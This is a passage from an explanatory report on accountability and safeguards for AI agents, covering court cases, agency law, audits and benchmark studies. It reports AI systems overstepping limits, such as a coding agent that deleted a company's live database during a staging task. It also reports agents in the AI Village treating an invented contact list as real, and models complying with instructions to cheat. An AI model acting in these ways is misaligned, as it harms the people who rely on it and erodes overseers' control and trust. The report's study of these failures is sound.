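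The usual way of paying doctors has the opposite fault. A doctor who earns a fee for each operation gains from operating, and an unnecessary operation can injure a patient as well as waste money. Providers may also resubmit a refused request, which should correct some mistakes, but only for patients whose doctors persist.

The amount saved can't show whether WISeR works, because Medicare saves as much by refusing a necessary operation as a useless one. But Medicare can check its refusals more easily than an employer can check its rejections of job applicants. Patients stay insured after a refusal, so their later claims could show whether they got worse or needed more expensive care.

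### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, put software in charge of public procurement because, he said, it could not be corrupted. In September 2025 he presented Diella, an AI avatar, as a minister and promised that "public tenders will be 100% incorruptible". The state's IT agency had built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*), and it had previously been an assistant on the government's public services website.

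Albanian law did not allow Diella to be appointed as a minister in the ordinary sense. The constitution requires every minister to be a natural person, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), and Diella was not in the cabinet that the president approved. Instead, a presidential decree made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for the virtual minister's "establishment and functioning", and the Albanian Government lists this among his duties. In Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the 'Virtual Minister' Be Carried Out?*, the presidency likewise says the provision gives a function to the prime minister. Rama therefore held whatever formal authority came with Diella's title.

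The opposition objected anyway, and its lawmakers walked out of parliament after Rama gave Diella the floor and the avatar said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional* reports that the Democratic Party said it would take the decree to the Constitutional Court. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Rama had created a distraction, since the opposition debated an avatar instead of the government's programme.

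A month after the appointment, DW found no evidence that Diella had any real part in decisions. An IT specialist it interviewed called Diella "just a chatbot". More than a year later, most of the promised work was still to come. In a speech published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said the government was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system. Diella would collect information about bidders from more than 40 public registers, so companies would no longer have to gather the documents themselves. It would also oversee how technical specifications are drafted, price limits calculated and bids evaluated, although the agency's summary adds that people would still make the decisions. The agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* reports that the economy minister aims to bring AI into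 procurement by the autumn of next year. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that Rama has also announced a second virtual assistant, named Gjoni.

If the government builds this system, Diella could have far more influence as an assistant than it had with a minister's title. If a specification calls for a machine that only one company makes, the contract is largely settled before anyone opens a bid. The official who signs at the end may see a properly run competition with one suitable offer.

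The promise of incorruptibility also offers limited protection, because people who can take bribes may still build and configure the software. In September 2026 ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that the agency that developed Diella was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. The allegation is unproven, and it is not that Diella itself rigged anything.

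Any claim that Diella has cleaned up procurement will need a fair baseline. By Rama's own figures, the share of procedures without open competition had already fallen from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% last year. In 2025, 23% of contracts had only one bidder, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. These figures can't show whether rival bidders secretly agreed who would win, so further improvement would be weak evidence that tenders had become honest.

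### What officials say about supervising agents

In a public body, civil servants supervise an agent on top of their other work. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials, three from federal agencies, two from state agencies and one from a municipality. The officials said that separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility can each veto a digital project in their organisations. These units get involved at particular moments, such as when a team starts a project or adds a feature, and oversight is not generally continuous after approval. Only one official knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority specifically over AI.

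Several officials described relations with these units as adversarial. Some teams cut back their proposals before showing them to anyone, which the interviewees called "self-censorship". They reported that projects went better when compliance specialists sat on the steering group from the start.

Schmitz and colleagues argue that approval at set moments will not work for agents, because agents produce far more events than a separate unit could review. They want the departments that use an agent to do much of the daily supervision, with some central oversight. This inference is reasonable, but it is the researchers' own, because the six officials were mostly describing ordinary software projects. All six had taken a course on AI that Schmitz coordinated, so they probably knew and cared more about the subject than most of their colleagues.

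The main difficulty for the proposal is that, according to the officials, few of their colleagues outside the digital units have much technical skill, and many already have a heavy workload. These employees tend to see monitoring an imperfect tool as one more burden, although the tool was supposed to save them time.

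## Who answers for a decision that software shaped?

When software makes a bad decision, the affected person usually complains to the employee who passed it on, who may have had little influence over the result. Courts in Europe and the United States have begun to consider the responsibility of the firms that supply the software, as well as that of the formal decision-maker.

### Workers who explain what they did not decide

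In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers, six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management, about the AI systems they used in their jobs. For each system, the researchers asked who issued the decision that mattered (authority) and who had to justify it or bear the consequences (accountability). They found three arrangements of authority and accountability.

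| Role of the software | Example | Who decides | What the worker answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | It flags an anomaly on a scan | The radiologist | Her own diagnosis |
| Arbiter | It approves or refuses a loan | The software | Explaining the refusal to the customer |
| Manager | It assigns staff to work stations | The software, unless staff depart from its plan | Any departure from the plan |

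The bankers were in the most awkward position. One said that customers don't ask the system why it turned them down, because "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer". A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations. One was approved and the other was refused, and he could only say that he was sorry. Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies had followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. The managers thought the software had missed these circumstances, but it gave them few ways to record an exception.

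Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for situations where workers remain answerable for outcomes that software now partly or wholly decides. It also occurs where software acts as a manager. A recruiting director said his team usually follows the AI recommendation and "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending".

His software and the radiologist's both produce recommendations, so the difference between them isn't technical. Lee and colleagues classified a system as a manager if the workplace expected staff to follow its recommendations and justify any departure. The Polish profiling software was also a manager by that test, although the ministry presented it as advice.

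The interviews can't show how common any of this is. Lee and colleagues chose the three fields for contrast, and each role occurred mainly in one field, so some of what they attribute to the arbiter role may come from working in a bank. They also interviewed only workers, not customers or the people who had bought the systems. *The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes similar findings from a longer field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology. In that study, having to explain decisions tended to push employees towards going along with the AI, unless they also went on learning from those conversations.

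The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a person who serves as a moral crumple zone protects the system's reputation. The bankers fit the term only loosely, because they described difficult conversations, not lawsuits or dismissals.

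### When a score counts as the decision

When a lender rejects a customer over a low credit score, the lender can point to the score, and the credit agency can say that the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this problem in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21) in December 2023. A woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

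The case turned on Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court took the conditions in turn:

1. There must be a decision. The Court read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability that someone will repay.
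2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which the regulation treats as a form of automated processing.
3. The decision must have a serious effect. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases, so the score itself had this effect.

The Court reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could not get a proper explanation from SCHUFA or the lender. SCHUFA would have made no decision, and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. To avoid that gap, the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The agency then needs one of the legal grounds that the GDPR allows for such decisions, such as explicit consent or a law that authorises them.

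The Court looked at what happened to people with low scores, whereas the majority in Joseph Pintarich's case against the Australian tax office had looked for a human mental process. Suppose 200 of a bank's applicants score below a certain level. If the bank refuses 195 of them, it clearly draws strongly on the score. If it asks all 200 for payslips and then lends to 80, it is much less certain that it does. The Court gave no percentage that would settle the question.

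This test applies whether or not the score is accurate. Aghion and Tirole's model implies that lenders should rely more on a score when it is more accurate, so an agency could become answerable for its scores by improving them. That seems right, since the agency would then have more control over who gets a loan.

The reasoning should also apply to software that ranks job applicants, if employers rarely open the lowest-ranked files. It applies less easily to the café owner in the slow queue, who would have to show that a delay of some weeks affects her as seriously as a refused loan. The GDPR also protects her only as an individual, so it would not protect a company that owned the café.

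### What the company must explain

The Court said more about explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet suggested the customer might not pay. Under the GDPR, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision.

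The Court held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. A complicated formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, since most people could not understand either. It may be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

For example, an agency might tell a woman that she scored 580, that the operator wanted 600, and that she would have scored 615 without an unpaid electricity bill from 2022. If the bill belonged to the previous tenant, she would know what to correct. The American bankers wanted something close to this for their customers, and one of them asked, "Which levers do I need to pull?" Such an explanation could also have helped the loan officer with the two friends by identifying the detail that separated them.

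The Court held that trade secrecy does not always justify withholding information from a customer. An agency that wants to protect its method must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may learn.

Explanations of single cases don't show whether there is a pattern across cases. One of Lee and colleagues' interviewees worked for a chain whose software assigned staff to stations, and he wondered why the same colleague was always at the bar. He could learn what would have put that colleague at a different station on Tuesday and still not know whether the software regularly gives some people the better work. For that he would need months of assignments and the criteria behind them.

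Language models make the Court's standard harder to meet. An agent can write a fluent reason for a refusal, but that reason may not describe the procedure that produced the refusal. A better way to find the reason is to change one fact in the case and run both versions several times, because the same application can get different answers. If the permit agent marks the café owner's file incomplete in 18 of 20 runs when the drainage plan is in her email, and in one of 20 when it is attached to the form, the city can tell her with some confidence what went wrong.

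### A vendor as the employer's agent

American law has no general equivalent of Article 22, so an applicant who wants to hold a vendor responsible has to show that the vendor fits an older legal category. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many large employers use for recruitment. He was rejected every time, once less than an hour after applying in the middle of the night. In 2023 he sued Workday, and not the employers, for discrimination.

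Federal laws against job discrimination apply to employers and their agents, meaning people or companies that act for them. Mobley argues that employers handed Workday a traditional part of their work, choosing which applicants to reject, so Workday must obey the same rules. Workday denies this and says that its customers control their hiring.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, refused to dismiss the claim. She reasoned that, if Mobley's account was correct, Workday's software did more than apply employers' criteria mechanically, because it recommended some applicants and rejected others. By contrast, a spreadsheet's maker doesn't become an employer's agent when the employer uses the spreadsheet to sort applicants. She rejected a second theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it finds workers for employers.

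Judge Lin was also concerned about a gap like the one in *SCHUFA*, where employers could escape responsibility for rejections by delegating them to a vendor's software, and the vendor could say that it was not the employer.

In May 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claim against Workday go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over who choose to join. The group could be very large, since Workday had told the court that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. These rulings allowed the case to proceed, but they did not establish that Workday was an agent or that its tools disadvantage older people. To prove that the tools do so, Mobley needs evidence about applicants whom employers never considered, and hiring records are an especially poor source of it.

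A company may also have promised its customers that people would decide. Families of two patients who had died sued the American insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. The insurer replied that the program was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the claims but let those based on the insurance contract proceed, because the insurer had stated in its policy documents that doctors and clinical staff made the decisions. To show that the insurer broke the contract, the families will have to show that the program actually made them.

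### What agency law offers

If the law can treat a vendor as an agent, perhaps it can treat the software as one too. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) examines how far the law on human agents can help govern software. In one example, a user tells a program to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user hasn't said which websites are acceptable, when the program should report back, or whether it may pass some of the work to other programs.

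Lawyers have dealt with such gaps for centuries in disputes about human agents, and they have developed rules for three of the main problems:

- **Authority.** An agent may do what she reasonably believes the principal wants. The principal may also have to honour a deal she had no permission to make, if his own conduct led the other party to think she had it.
- **Loyalty.** An agent must act for the principal's benefit. A buyer who takes a secret commission from a supplier breaks this duty even if the supplier's price is fair.
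- **Sub-agents.** An agent needs permission to appoint someone else to do the work, and she answers to the principal for what that person does.

These rules identify questions a company should settle before it installs a software agent. The rule on sub-agents is the most useful, because one program can now pass work to another vendor's program within seconds. If a purchasing agent uses a second vendor's program to check suppliers' finances and the check is wrong, the company will want a contract that makes the first vendor responsible for the error.

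The rule on appearances helps outsiders. A supplier who receives an order from a company's usual address can reasonably assume the company means it, whoever or whatever wrote the message. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result on different legal grounds in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay him.

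The analogy with a human agent fails for enforcement. A human agent who cheats her principal may lose her commission, her job and her savings, and knowing this makes her more careful. Software has no assets to pay damages with, and the threat of a lawsuit can't deter it. American agency law, as the standard restatement describes it, therefore treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Kolt adds that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all work badly for agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people can't interpret.

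Deterrence still works on the companies involved, so it matters which of them has to pay. Suppose a fault in a screening program costs each of 50 employers $20,000 a year in compensation, $1 million in total, and the vendor could fix it for $200,000. No single employer would pay $200,000 to save $20,000. The vendor would fix the fault if it had to pay the full $1 million. But if its contracts cap its liability at $2,000 a year per customer, the repair would save it only $100,000, and it would probably leave the fault in place.

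In other cases, one employer causes the fault with its own instructions, such as telling the program to prefer "recent graduates". That employer can correct the wording in a minute, while the vendor may not know about it, so a rule that always blamed the vendor would also work badly. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, thinks the most important remaining gaps in liability concern the developers of the underlying models, who are a step further from the harm than the vendor. Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, thinks the law can deal with many of the agents' mistakes and that harder questions arise when delegation becomes loss of control.

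### Vague goals and dishonest results

Under agency law, an employer often has to pay for harm an employee does in the course of work, even if nobody ordered it. But a manager's personal blame usually depends on what she knew or intended, so a manager who tells a software agent only to raise profits can later say she never asked it to mislead anyone.

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people make use of this kind of distance. In the main experiments, participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. Some reported the number themselves. Others had software report it, and the researchers varied how participants instructed the software.

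| How participants made the report | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the roll themselves | about 95% |
| Gave the software an explicit rule for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose examples from which the software learned | about half |
| Set a goal between accuracy and profit | 12–16% |

To cheat with explicit rules, a participant had to tell the software to report, say, a two as a six. With a goal, she could move a setting towards profit, and the software would produce a false report without her having to spell it out. The researchers argue that a vague interface makes cheating morally easier, and the pattern fits this explanation well.

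In further experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language to either a human or an AI model. They asked the models to cheat no more often than they asked the humans. Most of the humans refused fully dishonest instructions, but most of the models complied. Newer models may refuse more often. A ban on the specific kind of cheating worked better than a general reminder to be ethical, though it did not stop all of the cheating.

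The experiments involved die rolls for small sums, whereas in a sales department a manager risks her job and a customer may lose a significant amount of money. They also show what people do when an interface makes cheating comfortable, and a company can choose a different interface. Even so, they suggest a reason to treat setting a broad goal as a decision in its own right. If a manager tells an agent to maximise renewals and it misstates the cancellation terms, the company could ask whether she should have expected that, as well as whether she requested it.

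### One named owner

Companies often respond to these problems by naming one person responsible for each agent, as management consultants recommend. According to Bain, every action an agent takes must trace back to the person who authorised it, and that person is accountable for what the agent does.

Some support for this comes from impatience with the word "autonomous". AIhub published an argument that calling a failure "autonomous behaviour" seems to explain it without identifying anyone responsible, although people chose the agent's objectives and permissions. In September 2026 *MIT Sloan Management Review* and BCG asked a panel of experts whether responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail. SmarterArticles reports that 72% of the 29 who answered agreed. One of them, Chesterman, summed up the danger as "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human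 shrugged."

The panel's organisers then recommended naming a human accountable for every decision and governing the whole system, including its developers and the company that deploys it. SmarterArticles argues that these two recommendations work against each other. A company can name someone in a minute, but negotiating how to divide responsibility with a vendor may take months, so the company may never do more than name someone.

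Naming an owner has advantages. People with a complaint know whom to contact, and at least one employee has a reason to look at what the agent has been doing. It would also have reduced the confusion at the Department of Veterans Affairs over who had decided to cancel contracts.

Other proposals spread responsibility more widely. McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* divides it between the owner of the platform and the people who use the agent in their work. *Who should own AI?* (Smith, 2026) draws on a survey of 2,891 European leaders, which found that they already share accountability for complex outcomes across levels and departments. Smith concludes that naming an owner matters less than building accountability into decision rights, performance systems and managers' authority. The survey describes how organisations arrange responsibility now, so it can't show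 that agents with a single owner cause more harm.

The dispute becomes easier to judge once it is clear what the owner can change. Suppose the city makes the head of its permit office the owner of the permit agent, and three things go wrong:

| Problem | What she can do about it |
|---|---|
| Inspections take seven weeks because the agent groups them by district | Change the instruction |
| The vendor's new version misreads photographs | Send those files to officers, and complain to the vendor |
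| The city cuts the number of inspectors from four to two | Warn her superiors |

It is reasonable to blame her for the first problem if she knew about it and did nothing. For the other two, it is fair to hold her responsible only for how quickly she noticed them and whom she told. *Responsibility Before Automation* points out that the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An owner who can't change the agent's settings or stop it lacks the necessary authority, whatever her job title.

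At 400 applications a week, an agent that mishandles 1% of them makes about 200 mistakes a year. If the city disciplined the owner for each one, no sensible person would take the job, and whoever did would have a strong reason to hide mistakes. The city could instead hold the owner responsible for the error rate and for how long errors last, provided she has the logs and the time to find them.

The named owner also doesn't have to take on every kind of responsibility. She could take the café owner's call and get the file processed, while the city pays any compensation and then recovers what it can from the vendor. This arrangement will be hard to maintain after a serious failure, when a newspaper or a regulator wants to know who was responsible and the city has only her name on record.

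## Which safeguards fit the power to filter, frame and coordinate?

A safeguard has to match a particular failure. An officer who signs permits can't catch a mistake in a file that never reaches her, and restricting what a software agent may do won't improve a misleading summary. The agent's owner can answer for its error rate only if somebody measures it, and a final approval step measures very little. An organisation can test a safeguard by planting the failure it is meant to catch and counting how often it succeeds.

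### Reading a sample of the rejected cases

If a filter may be losing good cases, a person can read a random sample of what it rejected. Take the company whose software rejected 900 applications, 20 of them strong. At five minutes per file, the recruiter's options are:

| Files she reads | Strong applicants found, on average | Chance of finding none | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1 | 35% | about 4 hours |
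| 90 | 2 | 12% | 7.5 hours |
| 125 | 2.8 | 5% | about 10 hours |
| 185 | 4.1 | 1% | about 15 hours |

A sample of 90 is better for detecting a problem than for measuring its size. If the recruiter finds two strong applicants in it, the 95% range for the number among all 900 runs from 3 to 67. Rarer mistakes also require larger samples. If the software had rejected only five strong applicants, she would need to read about 400 files for a 95% chance of finding even one. So a company can detect a serious fault with a day or two of one person's work, but looking for a rare one may cost more than the fault does.

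Small samples become more useful when an office repeats them, because software tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose one in ten files in the permit agent's slow queue is actually complete. An officer who opens ten random files from that queue each week has a 35% chance of missing the problem in the first week, but less than a 2% chance of missing it four weeks in a row.

A recruiter's mistakes matter more when she checks a sample of files the software rejected than in ordinary recruitment, because nearly all the files are weak. If a sample of 90 contains two strong applicants, and she recognises both but also mistakes 2% of the weak ones for strong, she will pick out two strong applicants and about 1.8 weak ones. A second reader should check everyone she picks. Neither of them should know what the software decided, since its decision would act as a default. The company can hide that decision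 by mixing the sample with files the software accepted.

The recruiter can take more files from just below the cut-off, where mistakes are probably more common, as long as she takes some from every score and adjusts the estimate for the uneven sampling. A quicker test is to run the filter on cases with known answers. For example, the company could reword 50 successful old applications in unusual language and count how many get through. This tests for a weakness somebody has already thought of, whereas a random sample can also reveal weaknesses nobody has thought of.

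### Evidence, order and the list of options

The simplest safeguard for summaries is to put the evidence next to them. The permit agent could link each sentence of its draft to the page it came from, so that an officer can check a claim in seconds. Links don't help with omissions, though. The draft left out the exemption for open-sided structures, so there would have been no link to it for the officer to check.

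The office can test whether officers notice omissions. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) suggest slipping known errors into the work that people approve, then comparing what reviewers catch under their normal workload with what they catch when they have enough time. Suppose the office removes a decisive fact from each of 20 summaries but leaves it in the files. If officers notice 16 of the omissions when they have plenty of time but only six under their normal workload, they have the skill for real sign-off but lack the time.

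Varying the order of options measures how much the order matters, though it doesn't correct any single decision. If an agent lists three suppliers in random order and the order has no effect, the one at the top should win about a third of the contracts. If the top supplier wins 45% of 300 contracts, its position is almost certainly helping, but 45% of 30 contracts could easily be chance. A committee can also vote on every pair of suppliers instead of following the agent's agenda. Three votes would show the managers that their preferences form a cycle, and they could then choose a tie-break openly.

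The list should also include stopping as a proper result. In *When Agent Governance Helps*, Johnson and Naimi (2026) gave AI models simulated healthcare paperwork in which a tool sometimes recommended submitting a request that the facts of the case ruled out. One leading model overrode the tool every time, and another followed it every time. Permission to override the tool made no difference. Johnson and Naimi then noticed that their own instructions pushed the model to complete each case. They rewrote the relevant paragraph so that denying a request, asking for more information and escalating all counted as finished work, and the task that had been hardest to fix went from complete failure to a full pass. This result comes from one task, and they had not yet checked whether the new wording leads to too many refusals.

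### Rival recommendations

An executive who distrusts a recommendation can commission another that argues the opposite case. The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole gave a reason for this in *Advocates* (1999). In their model, a decision-maker can choose either of two opposing changes or keep things as they are, and she needs evidence on both changes. She can't observe how hard people look for it, so she has to base their pay on what she decides.

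Suppose an executive can raise a budget, cut it or leave it alone. An analyst can search for evidence for a raise, for a cut, or for both. Each search takes effort he values at $1,000 and succeeds 40% of the time. If the executive receives evidence for only one side, she moves the budget that way. Otherwise she leaves it alone. If the analyst earns a bonus whenever the budget changes, searching one side gives him a 40% chance of the bonus. Searching both raises his chance only to 48%, because two successful searches cancel out. The bonus must therefore be $12,500 to cover the effort of the second search, and the company will pay him $6,000 on average.

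Suppose two advocates each earn a bonus only if their own side wins. Each then has a 24% chance of getting it, so a bonus of about $4,170 is enough to persuade them both to search, and the two bonuses together cost $2,000 on average. If searches succeeded more than half the time, no bonus of this kind would persuade a single analyst to look on both sides.

A program searches for evidence on both sides without a bonus, so this saving disappears. But rival briefs can still show evidence that a single recommendation leaves out. A program that recommends leaving the budget alone might have found nothing, or it might have found strong evidence for both a rise and a cut. The executive would probably want to look further if she knew the evidence was strong. An advocate that omits awkward facts also does less damage when its opponent is looking for them.

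All this assumes that the rivals make different mistakes. Two products with different names may run on the same underlying model, or on models that learned from much the same text. A buyer can ask the vendors, but it's better to test both products on old cases with known answers. Suppose each product gets 50 out of 500 wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would fail on about five cases. If both fail on 40, the company is paying for a second product that can expose only ten of the first one's 50 mistakes.

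Models from different vendors can also lose their independence by reading each other's work. Reid and colleagues describe the AI Village, an experiment in which four agents, including OpenAI's o3 and two of Anthropic's Claude models, were organising an event together. The o3 agent referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. One of the Claude agents then created an empty file with a suitable name, and the agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people kept telling them it wasn't real. Rival programs should work from the original evidence and see each other's conclusions only when they have finished. Otherwise the second program may simply follow the first, as the model that followed the tool every time did.

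### What an agent should be able to touch

An agent that coordinates work needs the power to act, so its permissions matter as much as its advice. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software car-rental businesses rely on. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry reports that the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that its task concerned the staging environment, a separate copy of the system used for testing.

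In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the version of events from Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent found an access token, a digital key, on the user's computer, and the token gave it access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, but it concedes that its design didn't make clear which kind to choose. Railway's website allowed 48 hours to reverse a database deletion, but the agent used the interface meant for programs, which carried out deletions immediately.

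Railway recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that the 48-hour delay now covers commands from programs too. Railway's post also advertises its own agent tools, so its assurances deserve some caution. But a token limited to the staging environment would have prevented the deletion, regardless of how the agent interpreted its task.

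A delay protects less, because somebody has to notice the mistake before the delay ends. The loss of a live database is easy to notice, but if the permit agent cancelled an inspection by mistake, the café owner might not find out until no inspector arrived.

### A contract for the agent

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose settling such limits in a contract before an agent begins. They want permissions for high-stakes work to cover only the task at hand and to expire when it ends. An agent that delegates part of its work should pass on only the access that part requires. The contract also sets how often the agent reports and how somebody will check the result. If nobody can check the result, the organisation should keep splitting the task until somebody can check each part.

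For the permit agent's bookings, such a contract might contain these terms:

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Book an inspection for every approved permit, within three weeks |
| Access | Read the inspectors' calendars and add visits, but not cancel them |
| Passing work on | A route-planning program may receive addresses, but not applicants' files |
| Reports | Waiting times by district, every Monday |
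| When to stop and ask | No free slot within three weeks |
| Expiry | Access ends each month unless the head of the office renews it |

The three-week limit would have helped the café owner most. She waited seven weeks because of an agent that used its permissions exactly as the office intended, so narrowing its access to the calendars would not have shortened her wait. Restricting access prevents unauthorised actions, but when the agent follows a bad priority, the office needs a limit on results.

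Taking back an agent's permission can be harder than granting it. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent may check its authority only once, when it starts, and that programs it has launched may keep running after someone shuts it down. The system should check the agent's authority again before each important action, and a stop order has to reach every program working under the agent.

Long chains of delegation are also a problem, because the person at the top can't inspect the fifth program down. Tomašev and colleagues suggest fixed points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask for new authority. Since a program can't pay damages, its operator would have to accept the liability.

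Nobody has tested the proposal as a whole. Some of it, such as open markets in which agents bid for tasks and post bonds, is very different from how a city buys software. Tomašev and colleagues accept that for short, routine tasks the contract may cost more than the work is worth.

### Do written procedures improve an agent's work?

Many of these rules reach a language model as text, which it has to apply while doing the job. Anthropic found that a required price check helped its office shop, but longer procedures don't always help. Johnson and Naimi tested them on CHI-Bench, a set of 75 simulated tasks, with 25 in each of three areas of healthcare administration:

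- prior authorisation, in which a doctor's office asks an insurer to approve treatment in advance
- utilisation management, in which the insurer reviews such requests
- care management, in which staff organise a patient's continuing care.

An agent passed a task only if its work met every required check.

The researchers compared a general procedure of about 5,200 characters with a "definition of done" for each task, which set out what the finished work had to contain, based on the case's own documents and published standards. The table shows results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with one attempt per task except where noted.

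| Instructions | Prior authorisation | Utilisation management | Care management |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 24% | 8% | 40% |
| General procedure | 40% | 16% | 56% |
| Procedure and general decision rules | 48% | not tested | not tested |
| Procedure, decision rules and definition of done | 68% | 39% (average of five attempts) | 40% |

The rise from 40% to 68% is large, but it is based on only 25 tasks, with passes increasing from 10 to 17. The 95% interval for the higher figure is 48% to 83%. Adding the case facts to the general decision rules turned seven failures into passes and two passes into failures. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time.

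A bigger concern is that Johnson and Naimi had improved the definitions by studying the agent's failures on these same 25 tasks. They then froze the definitions and ran the test once more, so the result isn't the best of several runs, but it doesn't show how well the definitions would work on new tasks. Claude Opus 5, a newer model, passed 72% of the same tasks with similar instructions.

Johnson and Naimi attribute their results to spare capacity, arguing that a strong model can follow a long procedure and still do the task, while the procedure interferes with a weaker model's work. On 20 tasks, Alibaba's 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 passed two without help, one with the full procedure, and four with only a sentence telling it to reread whatever it had saved. These differences could easily be due to chance.

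The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't vary capacity directly, and their results fit it only loosely. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 12% to 32% on prior authorisation with the general procedure but got clearly worse at utilisation management. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, also a leading model, passed seven of 25 prior-authorisation tasks both with and without the procedure. The kind of task seems to matter at least as much as the model.

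Care management also shows a limit of contracts that depend on checkable results. Another AI model judged the quality of the written work in this area, and three rounds of better specifications did not resolve the problems it flagged. The fall from 56% to 40% may not be real, because the runs used different simulated patients. Still, it is easier to specify which billing code belongs on a form than what makes a care plan good.

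Nobody at the permit office can write a definition for each of 400 applications a week without doing much of the officers' work in advance. The office could write one for each common type, such as decks or shop signs, but the study didn't test definitions that general. The study also left out human approval and most other parts of the researchers' wider framework, so it provides evidence about instructions but little evidence about oversight.

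### When the agents belong to several organisations

A company that runs every agent in a process can log their actions, test them together and switch them off. Reid and colleagues examine cases where no single company runs all the agents. When organisations connect their agents under shared rules, as in an online marketplace, each controls only its own. On the open internet, an agent may deal with others that follow no common rules, and its owner should treat every message from them as untrusted.

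Suppose the café owner's architect uses an agent to file applications with the city's agent. The architect's agent marks a file "complete" when every box is filled in, but the city's agent counts a file as complete only when every plan is attached. Both agents work as their owners intended, but the application stalls. The city can't find the cause in its own logs, because only the architect's logs show why the file was marked "complete".

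Mistakes between organisations are also harder to undo. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer mistakenly authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers and days later corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. She could cancel the order if it were within a single company, but here the seller may already have shipped the goods, and she has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

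Most of the remedies need the other side's cooperation. Organisations can agree on the meaning of key terms, give each agent an identity traceable to a responsible party, and sign records so that any later change can be detected. A marketplace can require both agents to confirm the terms and then hold the deal for a cooling-off period. The participants can also test their agents together, because some failures involve no faulty agent. For example, several sellers' pricing agents may each learn that cutting prices leads the others to do the same, and settle on high prices without exchanging a message, which only someone who can observe all the sellers is likely to notice.

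Much of this prepares for a problem that is still small. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in several industries and, by mid-2026, had not seen one deliberately connect different agents, even across its own departments. Several of their examples of trade between agents still have a person on one side, such as Walmart's suppliers, who negotiate with its software. Their report presents its controls as options and has no data on how well they work between organisations. Shared rules are probably easier to agree on now than after each vendor has built its own system, but the companies that would have to pay for them have little immediate reason to.

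### Is software easier to audit than a person?

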